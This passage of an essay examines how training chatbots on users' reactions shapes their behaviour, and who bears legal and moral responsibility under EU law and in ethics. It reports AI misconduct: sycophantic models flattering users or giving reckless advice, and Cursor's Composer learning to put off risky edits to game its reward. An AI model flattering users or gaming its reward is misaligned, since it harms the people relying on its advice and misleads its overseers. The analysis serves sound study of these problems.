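| The user doesn't ask for a new answer | +3.6% | −7.9% | +24.7% |
| Both | +16.8% | −8.2% | +30.3% |

Rewarding replies led to the longest conversations but the smallest gain in retention, so Chai had to choose which kind of engagement to pursue. The researchers did not measure whether people were better off for staying. Some results in the paper have the letter X where a number should be. The abstract gives an increase in conversation length of up to 70%, but the experiments reach about 54%, partly through a switch to a different chatbot.

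Cursor, which makes a code editor, is a current example. SpaceX completed its purchase of the company in August 2026, according to Cursor (2026), and the editor became Grok Build on 30 November, according to Engadget's *Cursor has been officially Grok-ified* (2026). One of Cursor's models, Tab, suggests the programmer's next edit, which the programmer can accept by pressing a key. *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* (Jain, 2025) explains how Cursor trains Tab on these decisions, which are again reactions to one suggestion at a time. In Jain's simplified example, an accepted suggestion scores 0.75, a rejected one scores −0.25, and showing nothing scores 0. If the chance of acceptance is p, a suggestion scores p − 0.25 on average, so the model should make one only when p is above 25%. Cursor picks these values, as Meta picked the weight on hearts. If it picked 0.5 and −0.5 instead, a model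 trained on the same customers' reactions would wait until p is above 50%.

The new Tab made 21% fewer suggestions, and users accepted them at a 28% higher rate. Users therefore accepted about as many suggestions as before (0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01), and the benefit was that they saw fewer unwanted ones.

Cursor uses a similar method for Composer, a model that carries out longer coding tasks. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues report in *Improving Composer through real-time RL* that the company can turn users' responses into an improved version in about five hours. In a test of Composer 1.5, the model's edits survived in users' code 2.28% more often, and users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied follow-ups. But Composer also learned to put off risky edits by asking clarifying questions, because it wasn't penalized for code it didn't write. Cursor noticed this through monitoring and changed the reward. Meta's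 reward for hearts, by contrast, made its chatbot ask fewer questions.

Jackson and colleagues argue that real users are harder to fool than simulated users because they are trying to get something done. That is plausible for code that won't run, but less convincing for a security hole, which can remain in a codebase because nobody has noticed it.

Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5* confirms that Composer 2 and its successor both start from Kimi K2.5, an open model from the Chinese company Moonshot. The *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes reinforcement learning in simulated coding sessions, but Cursor writes on its product page that it also uses real interactions as reward signals. How much these interactions contribute to the current model is unclear. Cursor doesn't name the base models of Tab or Composer 1.5 in its posts about training on users' responses.

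### An imaginary running coach

Suppose firm A releases a general-purpose language model, and firm B builds a running coach on it, which it sells in the EU under its own name. B regularly shows customers two answers, asks which they prefer and retrains the model on their choices. Many customers are impatient to run and tend to pick the answer that lets them. Months later, a customer with a painful shin asks whether she can still do her long run. The coach tells her to go ahead, and a small stress fracture becomes a complete break.

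B collects comparisons between two answers, whereas Chai and Cursor used reactions to single answers. The legal rules don't distinguish between kinds of feedback.

### Provider and deployer

Under the AI Act, a provider is an organisation that develops an AI system or a general-purpose model, or has one developed, and places it on the market under its own name. A deployer uses an AI system under its own authority in the course of its work. A physiotherapy clinic that used B's coach with its patients would be a deployer. B is a provider, although people often call a company in its position a deployer because it runs a service on someone else's model.

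The Act treats the model and the finished system separately. B is the provider of the coach, and A is the provider of the model inside it. For an ordinary chatbot, the system provider's duties are not very demanding. B must, for example, make sure people know they are talking to an AI.

A's duties as a model provider are heavier. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, A must keep technical documentation, give companies like B enough information to understand the model's capabilities and limits, have a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training content. Providers of the most capable models must also assess and reduce "systemic risks". These duties have applied since 2 August 2025, and the Commission has been able to enforce them with fines since 2 August 2026. Providers of models already on the market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply.

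### When retraining makes B the provider of the model

B takes on some of these duties if it changes A's model enough. Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025), B becomes the provider of the modified model if its retraining uses more than a third as much computation as A used to train the original.

If B can't be expected to know or estimate A's figure, the threshold is instead fixed at a third of 10²⁵ operations for a model with systemic risk and a third of 10²³ for other models, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models*. B can also become the provider without retraining the model if A has explicitly excluded its use in the EU and B builds it into a product there.

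Training on customers' choices will rarely take close to a third of the computation used to train the original model. Each of Meta's runs with heart reactions took at most two days on 256 H100 processors, or about 4 × 10²² operations even at the processors' peak speed of roughly 10¹⁵ operations a second. The Commission associates 10²³ operations with a model of one billion parameters, so a model with 70 billion, like Meta's, would need about 7 × 10²⁴ for the same amount of text. A third of that is more than 50 times what Meta's run could have used. The threshold would not have applied to Meta, which was retraining its own model, but B could make its coach equally effusive with as little computation.

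Cursor, by contrast, is over the threshold if its own figure is right. It says that 85% of the computing for Composer 2.5 went into its additional training, more than five times the 15% that presumably represents Moonshot's work. If a specialised coding model counts as general-purpose, Cursor would be its provider. But much of that training used code and artificial tasks, so we can learn little from this case about the effect of customers' reactions.

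Computing power is a poor measure of how much training on preferences changes a model's behaviour. Slaughter and May's *Long awaited GPAI guidelines published ahead of 2 August deadline* describes the compute threshold as only an indication of the real test, which is whether the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. On that reading, a small training run with a drastic effect might make a company a provider. The Commission's FAQ, however, limits that role to companies whose modifications use more than a third of the original model's training compute. The Commission also says that its guidelines aren't binding and that only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

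Little would change for the runner even if B crossed the threshold. B would have to document its modification and the new training data, presumably including its customers' comparisons. That record would be useful, but it would not by itself correct a preference for encouraging answers.

### High-risk systems and feedback loops

The Act sets stricter rules for "high-risk" systems, such as those that sort job applications or decide who gets credit. A running coach is probably not high-risk, unless B sells it to diagnose injuries, which could make it a medical device.

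Under Article 25, a company can become the provider of a high-risk system it didn't build by putting its own name on the system, substantially modifying it, or changing the purpose of an ordinary system so that it becomes high-risk. A modification is substantial if the original provider did not plan for it when it assessed the system and it either affects compliance with the Act's requirements or changes the system's purpose. Retraining that the provider planned and documented in advance therefore doesn't count as substantial. When the role passes to another company, the original provider must still give the new one the information and help it needs, unless the original provider had clearly ruled out turning its system into a high-risk one.

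Article 15 contains the rule that most closely addresses training on users' choices. If a high-risk system continues to learn after its release, its provider must eliminate or reduce as far as possible the risk that biased outputs influence the system's future inputs. Suppose B instead sells a hiring tool that shows recruiters two shortlists, and trains the next version on which one they pick. If the tool already ranks older applicants too low, few of them reach either shortlist, so recruiters rarely get the chance to choose them and the new training data reinforces the old ranking. B would have to prevent this or correct for it.

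The rule covers only biased outputs, and it is doubtful whether a general habit of flattery counts as a "bias". It also applies only to systems that "continue to learn". A model like Composer, with a new version every few hours, arguably fits that description, but a model that its maker retrains twice a year fits it less well.

Companies don't have to comply with these rules yet. An amendment that took effect in July 2026 postponed the duties for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028, depending on the kind of system, as The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

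### Compensation for the runner

The AI Act gives the runner no right to compensation, so she would seek it under the law that implements the European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), usually known as the Product Liability Directive. The directive treats software as a product and, like the American claims about defective design, doesn't require proof that anyone was careless. She has to prove that the coach was defective, that she suffered damage and that the defect caused it.

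The directive covers death, physical injury such as a broken leg, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to private property and the loss of private data. If the chatbot had instead praised a hopeless business plan and she had lost her savings, she would need a different legal basis, such as contract law. The directive therefore excludes much of the everyday harm that a flattering model can do.

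The rules apply to products that companies place on the market or put into service after 8 December 2026. EU Monitor's *Directive 2024/2853* gives member states until 9 December to write them into national law. Member states may not make the rules stricter or milder except where the directive allows it. If the runner's country is late, she generally can't rely on the directive itself against a private company, though the courts must interpret existing national law in line with it as far as they can. Rules from 1985 still cover earlier products. A chatbot that B launched in 2025 and has retrained ever since would be a difficult case, because the parties could disagree about whether the latest version is a new product.

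### Was the coach defective?

A product is defective if it does not provide the safety that people are entitled to expect. Article 7 lists circumstances that a court must consider, including the effect of any ability to "continue to learn or acquire new features" after release. A company whose product can learn therefore can't expect a court to judge the product only by how it behaved at release.

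The court must also take account of reasonably foreseeable use and the needs of the product's intended users, and runners predictably ask about pain. If B relies on a notice that the coach does not give medical advice, the court can consider it as part of how B presented the product. But under Article 15 of the directive, B can't use its terms to exclude or limit its liability to her.

If B withdraws the version that advised her, as OpenAI withdrew its April 2025 update, the court can take that into account too. But releasing a better version doesn't by itself prove that the earlier one was defective, so B has no good legal reason to delay a correction.

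### Who counts as the manufacturer

B is a manufacturer because it sells the coach under its own name, regardless of how much it changed A's model.

If B instead offers A's chatbot under A's name, Article 8 makes B a manufacturer only if it substantially modifies the product outside A's control. Where product safety rules don't define a substantial modification for that kind of product, the directive supplies a test with two parts. The change must alter the product's original performance, purpose or type in a way that the manufacturer did not foresee in its initial risk assessment, and it must create a new hazard, change the existing one or increase the risk. Retraining that makes the chatbot more likely to tell injured people to run would meet the second part. Whether it meets the first depends on A's risk assessment. If A foresaw there that customers' choices might make its chatbot less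 cautious, B could argue that its modification was not substantial.

A's model is a component of B's coach, because "component" includes intangible items such as software. A is liable to the runner if its model was defective and made the coach defective. A would argue that its model gave careful answers when B received it. Article 11 contains two defences that fit this argument. One covers defects that probably arose after a product reached the market, and the other covers defects that come from the design of the larger product.

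A loses the first of these defences if the defect comes from software or a substantial modification within its control. That includes modifications A carries out itself and those by others that it "authorises or consents to". The runner's lawyers could argue that A consented by granting a licence that allows retraining. A court might agree, or it might hold that general permission is not consent to a particular change. The second reading seems fairer to A, which never saw the customers' comparisons, but the wording also allows the first.

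If A and B are both liable, the runner can claim the full amount from either, and the one that pays can seek a contribution from the other under national law. She would have no claim against A if volunteers had released the model as free and open-source software outside any commercial activity, because the directive doesn't apply to such software.

### A defect that appears after launch

Suppose B launches a cautious coach in January 2027 and retrains it every month. By June it has become too encouraging, and the runner breaks her leg. B could truthfully say that the product was safe at launch. For most products this would be a good defence, because a manufacturer isn't liable for a defect that probably arose after it put the product on the market.

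B can't use this defence, because the defect came from software updates within its control. It also can't avoid liability by doing nothing, since the same exception covers a failure to supply updates necessary for safety. If B discovers in May that the coach's advice has become reckless and leaves the coach running, B remains liable.

A company also has a defence if nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge of the time. The directive refers to the "objective" state of knowledge, so B could not rely on this defence by showing that its own staff had never heard of sycophancy. By 2027, researchers had been publishing on sycophancy for years. The directive's test is stricter than the conditions for moral blame that Porter and colleagues describe, which depend partly on what the company itself could reasonably have foreseen.

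### The other customers and the runner herself

Under Article 13, B owes the runner just as much even if its customers made the coach reckless by voting for reckless answers, because a third party's act or omission doesn't reduce a manufacturer's liability for a defective product. The same is true if a rival's employees submitted large numbers of false votes. B could try to recover the money from them under national law, but the runner wouldn't have to wait for the outcome.

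She also couldn't use the directive to sue the other customers, since it makes only businesses in the supply chain liable. It is less clear whether she could sue a company that sells comparison data, as Arena does. "Component" covers intangible items, but it is debatable whether a dataset becomes part of a model that has merely learned from it.

The runner's own fault can reduce or eliminate her compensation. If she ignored a doctor's instruction to rest, a court that put her share of the fault at 25% could cut a €40,000 award to €30,000. Her earlier votes for encouraging answers would be much harder to fault. B had asked for her preference and, unless it had explained the risk, she had no reason to think an honest reply was dangerous.

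### Evidence

B has the comparisons, the earlier versions of the model and the test results. Once the runner has presented enough to make her claim plausible, the court can order B to disclose relevant evidence, to the extent necessary and proportionate. B can ask the court to protect its trade secrets, but if it fails to disclose the required evidence, the court presumes that the coach was defective.

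The court must also presume a defect, a causal link or both if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the runner shows that what she alleges is likely. B can try to rebut any of these presumptions. Like the Raines, the runner has to connect the product's defect with the harm, but she doesn't have to connect the users' feedback with the defect. B's best argument may be that she would have gone running anyway.

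A product is also presumed defective if it breaches mandatory safety rules meant to prevent the kind of harm that occurred. Once Article 15 of the AI Act applies, this presumption could help a patient injured by a medical system that learned from biased feedback. It would seldom help a rejected job applicant, because the directive does not cover the loss of a job opportunity.

### If A carries out the retraining

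If B lacks the equipment to train a large model, it could send the comparisons to A and receive a retrained model. Cursor similarly used infrastructure from an outside company, Fireworks, to train Composer, according to Sequoia Capital's *How Cursor Trained Composer on Fireworks*, although Fireworks had not made the base model.

Orrick's *Guidelines on the Scope of the Obligation for GPAI Models* (2025) explains that further training by the original provider, or on its behalf, never creates a new model under the AI Act. If A offers the result as a version of its own model, A remains the provider, however much computing it used. It is less clear who the provider is if A only runs the training program and B chooses the data and the goal. B then "has" the modified model "developed", in the words of the Act's definition, and might be its provider if the retraining passed the threshold.

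A's position under the Product Liability Directive is considerably worse than before because A modified the model itself. Whether its licence amounted to consent no longer matters, and A can't plead that the defect appeared after it first released the model. A can still try to show that the defect came from the design of B's coach or from B's instructions. This would be a good defence if B decided what to ask customers, which replies to use and how strongly to train on them. If A's service set β and the other training options by default, and B only uploaded a file of comparisons, A would find it difficult to blame B's instructions. B remains liable to the runner either way because the coach still carries its name.

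### If B changes only the system prompt

B could leave the model unchanged and give it standing instructions to be an upbeat running coach. Customers' choices might still shape the coach if B tested two sets of instructions, showed customers an answer from each and kept the set whose answers they chose more often.

Writing a prompt uses no training compute, so B would not become the provider of A's model under the Commission's threshold, but it would still be the provider of the coach. A prompt can also make B the provider of a high-risk system under Article 25, for instance by instructing a general-purpose chatbot to rank job applicants.

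The runner's claim against B barely changes, since B still sells the coach under its own name. Her claim against A may become stronger. Either company could test where the fault lies by running her question with and without B's prompt. If the model gives reckless advice even without the prompt, the fault was probably in the component that A supplied. If it gives reckless advice only when the prompt includes the instruction never to discourage anyone, the fault lies in B's design.

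If the chatbot carried A's name instead of B's, B would probably not be a manufacturer. A company that sells access to a chatbot expects its customers to write prompts, so A would probably have foreseen ordinary prompts in its risk assessment. Even if a court found that the prompt was a substantial modification outside A's control, B would escape liability if it proved that the prompt did not affect the defective part of the product.

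## The arguments for concentrating, sharing or denying responsibility

European law can require a company to compensate the injured runner whether or not anyone there deserves blame. People defend four views on who is to blame: the developer is responsible for everything, raters and users share responsibility with the developer, the deployer is responsible, or nobody is fully to blame. They disagree partly about facts, such as how well a developer can predict what its model will do, and partly about whether designing a process makes someone responsible for whatever it produces.

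### The developer answers for everything

In 2018 Jan Leike and other AI researchers claimed that their plan for training systems on human feedback was "agnostic to the ethical paradigm", provided there was enough feedback. Lambert, Gilbert and Zick (2023) reply in *The History and Risks of Reinforcement Learning and Human Feedback* that the organisation that builds an application with RLHF must still specify the ethics it used and answer questions about whose preferences it included and how it weighed them.

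Lambert and colleagues also mention impossibility theorems, which prove that no way of combining people's preferences can meet every standard of fairness at once. A developer that only wanted to pass on what people chose would still have to decide which standard to give up. Lambert and colleagues ask, for example, whether instructions about healthcare should count the same as choices about food. They add that a reward model may inherit biases from the language model it starts from, and these biases would not come from users' choices.

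This position is narrower than the claim that the developer answers for everything. An organisation can owe the public an explanation of its decisions without being to blame for every result, and the organisation that builds the application may be a deployer using someone else's model. The broader claim also depends on the premise that whoever designs a process is responsible for all its results because they could have designed it differently.

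Elections are hard to reconcile with that premise, because the people who design a voting system aren't responsible for who wins. Similarly, Meta's researchers chose to reward heart reactions, but nobody there wanted the chatbot to keep saying goodbye as a result.

The best reply is that developers, unlike election officials, don't have to accept the result. A developer can examine the trained model and refuse to release it, so a developer that releases it becomes responsible for the result. This argument is convincing wherever the developer could have seen the fault. It does not cover faults that another company adds later, or the conduct of someone who deliberately casts false votes.

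The answer therefore fits the GPT-4o update and Meta's experiment, in which one company chose the signals, their weights and who would get the model. It fits Chatbot Arena less well, because Arena's own decisions can mislead developers and the public. It fails for the running coach if the supplier's model gave careful answers until the coaching company retrained it. The claimants in the American lawsuits mostly sue OpenAI, but others may still be morally responsible.

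### Raters and users share responsibility

Benhammou (2025), in *Beyond the prompt*, argues that AI governance concentrates on developers, although users now also help train and refine models. She concludes that developers and users share responsibility for aligning the models. Users influence models through their feedback and by telling a model that a correct answer is wrong. They also use models to generate large amounts of text, which can make later models worse if developers train on it.

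Benhammou asks whether it is fair to hold users accountable for every prompt if they can't check what their influence does, and she leaves the question open. But she thinks individuals can control their own ignorance, since they can learn what a system can do before they rely on it.

In her survey, 71% of the 35 people whose answers she could use said they knew that feedback helps to train models, and 63% said they knew that inaccurate feedback could affect them. But she recruited through LinkedIn and WhatsApp, and nearly half of the respondents were advanced users of generative AI, so the public may well know less.

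Users together set the direction of training, so a defender of shared responsibility can object to considering them one at a time. But their combined effect is a weak basis for blame, because users who never see one another's votes cannot agree to vote differently. They can act together in public, as they did when they complained about the GPT-4o update, but by then the developer has already trained the model.

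Responsibility also depends on whose model a choice affects. In the OpenAI-funded report *Risk Alignment in Agentic AI Systems*, Clatterbuck, Castro and Muñoz Morán (2024) discuss responsibility shared among developers, users and AI agents, which are systems that carry out complex actions with little supervision. They contrast an agent that copies its user's attitude to risk with one whose attitude the developer sets or tightly limits. Someone who trains a personal assistant to take risks with their own money has made a decision about their own affairs, while someone who picks one of two ChatGPT answers may affect strangers without knowing it.

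Clatterbuck and colleagues also observe that chatbots affect society largely through people who act on what they read. A user who follows reckless advice may share responsibility for that action, whether or not they have ever rated answers.

Of the people in the earlier cases, someone who casts false votes on Chatbot Arena fits this answer best. Anthropic's most prolific workers fit it to some extent, because they had some freedom to decide what "helpful" meant. OpenAI's contractors fit it less well because they followed instructions, and the users who gave Meta's chatbot a heart or chose between two ChatGPT answers hardly fit it. In the lawsuits, nobody has shown that any particular user's feedback contributed to a death.

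### Three roles a rater can have

How much responsibility raters take on also depends on what the developer wants from them. Coyne distinguishes three roles: extending the designers' judgement, supplying evidence, and exercising authority. The difference is clearest when a rater and the designers disagree, for example when the rater marks an answer as harmful and the designers think it is harmless.

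If the rater's job is to apply the designers' judgement to cases the designers have no time for, a rater who disagrees with them has misjudged what they think, and they can overrule the rater without further thought. If the rater supplies evidence, the designers have a reason to reconsider, because the rater may know something they don't. If the rater belongs to a group with authority, the designers have a reason to change the model even if they still believe they are right, much as a losing party accepts a vote.

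Coyne divides evidence into two kinds. Whether a chatbot has given the right dose of a medicine is a question of fact, so the developer should ask people who know about medicine. Whether a word is offensive depends on what a community thinks, so the developer needs a representative sample of that community or people who are good at judging its views. If raters disagree about the dose, someone is usually wrong, but their disagreement about the word may be what the developer needs to know.

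| Role | Whom the developer should choose | A question that suits the role | Who is responsible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extending the designers' judgement | People who judge as the designers would | Which answer best fits company policy? | The developer, entirely |
| Evidence about facts | People with relevant knowledge | Given what you know, is this true? | Mainly the developer, less so if it had good reason to trust the raters |
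| Evidence about a community's views | A representative sample, or good judges of the community | Would most people find this offensive? | As for evidence about facts |
| Authority | A random, representative sample | Should the system be able to produce this? | Partly the group that decides |

The last column follows from Coyne's argument that evidence and authority give a developer some grounds for not interfering, and so spread responsibility to some degree. He doesn't think spreading responsibility is always good. It may be better for the developer to keep all of it, if only to make sure somebody is responsible for harm. A developer that relies on experts is still responsible for its choice of experts.

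Coyne recommends different roles for different subjects. Designers can decide whether a chatbot sounds excited or neutral, since it is their product and their reputation. People with authority should decide whether it says who won the 2020 American presidential election or refuses to answer. Coyne accepts that there is a fact about who won, but thinks a refusal to answer raises a question of democratic legitimacy. He would therefore collect judgements separately for each kind of question. Someone must then decide how much each set counts, and he admits that his proposal doesn't settle who.

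A developer that selects raters for agreeing with it can't also claim that they speak independently for the public. Raters can more easily serve as both a source of evidence and an authority, as juries do. People have reason to accept a jury's verdict both because juries tend to find the truth and because courts pick jurors at random.

According to Coyne, OpenAI's contractors for InstructGPT mostly extended the researchers' judgement and Anthropic's early workers mostly supplied evidence, though both companies mixed in elements of another role. He also warns that raters who don't know which role they have may pick different ones, which could partly explain why they so often disagree.

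### Why volunteers are not representatives

A question such as "Which response do you prefer?" could suit the role of authority because, as Coyne notes, it need not be a request for evidence about anything. Having users in this role would be convenient for a company, which could then describe a model's personality as the public's decision.

Coyne thinks raters can acquire authority as a group, though not individually, if they are a random or representative sample of the population and so resemble a small legislature. The developer probably also has to consent to their having this authority.

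People who volunteer their reactions don't meet the first condition. ChatGPT's voters are people who use the product, happen to see the question and answer it. Hearts appeared on about 0.1% of Meta AI's messages, and Arena's voters lean towards software developers. People who never use a chatbot have no vote, even if its answers to others affect them. More volunteers would not solve this. A company could give extra weight to groups that vote too rarely, but that corrects only for differences it can measure, and people who like to click on answers may differ from everyone else in ways it can't measure.

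No developer in these cases promised to follow users' votes. OpenAI kept the right to interpret the feedback and withdrew a model that its test users had liked. The votes are therefore at most evidence, mainly of what those users liked at the time.

Companies could get closer to real authority with Collective Constitutional AI, a method Coyne also discusses. An outside body writes the principles, and an AI model applies them to answers. If the body is representative and the developer commits to the principles, the developer can fairly say that it did not decide alone.

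### Responsibility laundering

A company that treats volunteers as representatives may also mislead people about its own role in the result. Coyne warns of "responsibility laundering", in which a developer advertises that it relies on independent evidence or the public's authority but keeps much of the control. Responsibility then seems to shift to the raters, though the developer still bears most of it.

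He takes the idea from Rubel, Castro and Pham's *Agency Laundering and Information Technologies* (2019), which explains it with an example set in an invented university. A department head wants to abolish phlogiston studies, named after a substance that chemists once believed in. She has the power to do it but wants to avoid a quarrel, so she hands the decision to a committee whose members she knows agree with her. When colleagues complain, she tells them the committee made the decision.

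On their definition, someone launders their agency if five things are true. Applied to a chatbot, a company would have to

- be morally responsible for how the model behaves,
- give users' choices a causal role in that behaviour,
- credit those choices with some relevant merit, such as neutrality,
- thereby obscure how much its own decisions contributed, and
- as a result, fail to account properly for what happened.

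The last condition matters most because, for Rubel and colleagues, being responsible means that others can rightly ask for your reasons, and laundering keeps them from doing so. They compare the first head of department with another who also appoints a committee she expects to abolish the subject, but does so because she believes in running the department democratically. The second head has laundered nothing, because the appointment is the only decision she has to explain.

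One of their real examples resembles the defence that "users wanted it". Uber predicted when fares would be high and used the predictions to get drivers onto the road. Travis Kalanick, then its chief executive, said the market set the price, although Uber had designed the fare system. A developer makes a similar argument when it attributes a chatbot's personality to its users after choosing the question, the weights and β itself.

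One might object that the users really did choose. Rubel and colleagues answer a similar objection about Facebook, whose software offered advertisers anti-Semitic categories drawn from users' profiles. In their view, those users were responsible for what they wrote, but we can infer little from this about Facebook's responsibility.

OpenAI's handling of the GPT-4o update is not a clear case of laundering responsibility. The company cited users' approval as a reason for launching, but it then accepted that it was responsible for interpreting their feedback and described how it had used the ratings. The charge would be much stronger if OpenAI had only cited users' approval.

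### The deployer answers

An older rule about machines makes the operator responsible as long as the machine works as its manufacturer specified, and the manufacturer responsible if it doesn't. For example, you are at fault if you burn your house down with an ordinary candle, but the manufacturer is at fault if the candle explodes. When the developer and the deployer are different companies, this rule would make the deployer responsible for a model that works as the developer specified. Matthias (2004) describes the rule in *The responsibility gap* but argues that it fails for machines that learn.

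The rule depends on control. A manual describes what the machine will do, and an operator who follows it accepts responsibility for the consequences. A deployer also decides what to use a model for and earns money from that use. It seems unfair for a company to keep the profits from a model that coaches runners and leave the costs to injured runners or a distant supplier.

But nobody can write such a manual for a language model. A supplier can describe its tests and the model's known weaknesses, but not every answer the model might give. A deployer that rents a model usually can't inspect how the developer used feedback. By Matthias's reasoning, an operator with less control bears less responsibility.

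However, the deployer chose to offer the product without a reliable manual. It knows what its customers are likely to ask, so it can test the model on those questions, and it can stop offering the service. These are good reasons to hold it responsible for using a model where it is unsafe, but not for a fault that the developer knew about and hid.

This answer works well for the running coach, whose seller both chose how the model would be used and retrained it. In *Garcia*, it would make Character Technologies more responsible than Google, though the judge let claims against both go forward. It doesn't help divide responsibility in the cases about ChatGPT and Meta AI, because the deployer was also the developer. It places too much responsibility on a company that chose Llama 4 Maverick for its Arena ranking, because the company got a different model from the one ranked.

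### Nobody is fully to blame

Matthias argues that neither the manufacturer nor the operator can justly be held responsible for some of what a learning machine does. He starts from the usual conditions for responsibility, which are knowing the facts and being free to choose between alternatives. A machine that learns while it operates changes the rules it acts on, so neither its manufacturer nor its operator can predict what it will do in a given situation. Society won't give up such machines because they are too useful, so some harm will come from actions that nobody controlled well enough to be held responsible for. He calls this the responsibility gap.

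In one of his examples, a lift that learns an office building's traffic one day leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour, and he misses an important meeting. The manufacturer may be able to prove that average waiting times will eventually be as short as possible, but the lift learns by trial and error, so mistakes along the way are part of how it works.

Matthias adds that as programmers lose control, some of it passes to the machine's surroundings, including potentially many users. This description could apply to a chatbot that learns from users' thumbs and heart reactions. The users gain influence, but not enough knowledge or control to take over responsibility.

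In *Irresponsible Counselors*, Bertina and Shakeri (2026), who work at the company Bertix AI, apply the argument to chatbots that give personal advice. They write that there is "no single responsible subject" behind the advice, because responsibility is spread across designers, service providers, regulators and the user. But several parties may still be responsible, and one of them may be much more responsible than the rest.

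*Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* argues that autonomous systems don't necessarily create a responsibility gap, and that a gap would not necessarily be a problem. The case of flattery supports the first claim. A developer can't predict every sentence its chatbot will write, but it can measure how often the chatbot agrees with users who are wrong. Matthias dismisses such statistics because they can't rule out a particular error. That is fair for a single delay on the 34th floor, but the fault in a sycophantic model is the rate itself, which a developer can measure before release.

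Most chatbots also differ from his lift in when they learn. A developer usually trains and tests a version before releasing it, which gives the developer a chance to check how users' reactions have changed the model. Cursor's Composer is closer to the lift because a new version comes out every few hours, yet Cursor still noticed that the model had learned to put off risky edits.

Matthias could reply that tests miss things, as they did in Williams and colleagues' simulation, where a model behaved worst with a few vulnerable users. A developer that ran every test it could reasonably have known about, and still released a harmful model, might not be to blame. This gap in responsibility is real but narrow. The GPT-4o update falls outside it because OpenAI ran no release test for sycophancy and had heard doubts from its testers. Maverick does too, because Meta knew which version it had submitted.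 The cases of the hearts and the running coach also fall outside it, because Meta's researchers had seen the effects of hearts on their models, and the coach's seller could have asked it about a painful shin. Whether the deaths in the lawsuits fall within the gap depends on facts that no court has established.

### Many hands and a single vote

Blame can also seem to disappear because so many people contributed. The political theorist Dennis Thompson described this "problem of many hands" in government in 1980, and the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum applied it to computing in 1996. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* adds that when something goes wrong, people expect an account of what happened, and that complex systems make it harder to say who was responsible.

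Suppose one employee writes guidelines asking raters to reward warmth, another adds users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the reward, an analyst reports that test users liked the result, and a manager approves the launch. The chatbot then encourages a man to put his savings into a café that is bound to fail. Each of the four can truthfully say that their decision would have done no harm without the others. The GPT-4o update, which combined several changes, had a similar history.

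Each of them may still deserve more than a quarter of the blame, because blame isn't a fixed sum that a court can divide, as compensation is. If two people push a stolen car into a river, neither is less to blame because the other helped. The company could also have made somebody responsible for checking the combined result.

Voters have no such remedy, and each of them contributes far less. Suppose 1,000 people choose between answers A and B, and 600 prefer A. With β = 0.1 and a starting model that gives both answers equally often, the trained model gives A about 98.30% of the time. If one person switches from B to A, the figure rises to about 98.36%. This assumes that the reward model reproduces the votes exactly. In practice, training errors could easily hide the effect of a single vote.

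The vote has a tiny effect on any one person who asks the question, but many people may ask it. Over a million answers, that one vote produces nearly 700 more copies of A. If A is harmful, "my vote made no difference" is a poor excuse. A vote matters more when opinion is evenly divided. If A gets 501 votes instead of 500, its share of answers rises from 50% to about 51%, or about 10,000 more copies in a million.

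Even a vote that wasn't needed can count as a cause. A needs 597 votes to appear more than 98% of the time. If it gets 600, no single vote was necessary, but each belongs to a group of 597 that would have been just enough. Each vote therefore passes the causation test that Porter and colleagues suggest.

A voter's blame depends on what they knew and wanted, and hardly at all on the size of their vote's effect. An honest voter is excused because they did what the company asked and had no reason to expect harm, even if they cast the 501st vote, whose effect is about 15 times that of the 601st. But someone who recognises A as dangerous medical advice and votes for it so that others will see it has done wrong, even if the company discards the vote.

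Organised voting also makes the effect large. If 50 of the 1,000 people agree to switch from B to A when opinion is evenly divided, A rises from 50% to about 88%. Each member of the group can foresee this, and the organiser has more control than any of them. If they vote for something they know is false or harmful, they share the blame, as dishonest voters on Arena do. But people who sincerely prefer a warmer chatbot and encourage others who agree to vote do nothing wrong. They only make the vote less representative, and it is the company's job to allow for that.

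### Blame for past harm and duties to prevent more

Matthias mostly treats moral responsibility and legal liability together, which makes the responsibility gap he describes look wider than it is. He thinks it is unjust to hold people responsible for what they couldn't control. This argument is persuasive about blame, but much less so about paying for damage. A company can owe compensation as a cost of selling a risky product, without anyone accusing it of wrongdoing. Matthias himself notes that society already spreads the cost of blameless accidents through taxes and insurance.

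Even when no one is to blame for a harm, the duty to prevent the next one remains. The first company whose chatbot learned an unexpected bad habit from users' reactions might have had a good excuse. Once the company knows about the habit, it has to correct it, and once it publishes what happened, other developers lose the excuse too. The whole industry lost it when OpenAI published its account of the GPT-4o update.

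The developer's duties are the heaviest because it can do the most. Lambert and colleagues suggest that developers compare the scores a reward model gives to harmful and neutral texts, and look for odd text that scores unexpectedly high. They also want developers to tell users which preferences a model is meant to reflect. They propose rules for what a reward model should and shouldn't learn, and accept that this may make models perform worse in the short term. Coyne's argument adds a duty to decide what raters are for, and not to claim that a vote among volunteers has the public's authority. In Europe, some duties of this kind are already law.

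A deployer should test the model with its own customers' questions, warn them about known faults and tell the developer what it finds. Raters can point out instructions that seem to reward flattery, provided the developer gives them a way to do so without risking their pay. Users owe much less. They should not vote for answers they believe are false or dangerous, and they should skip the question if they can't tell which answer is better, though it is reasonable to ask them to skip only if the company shows them how.
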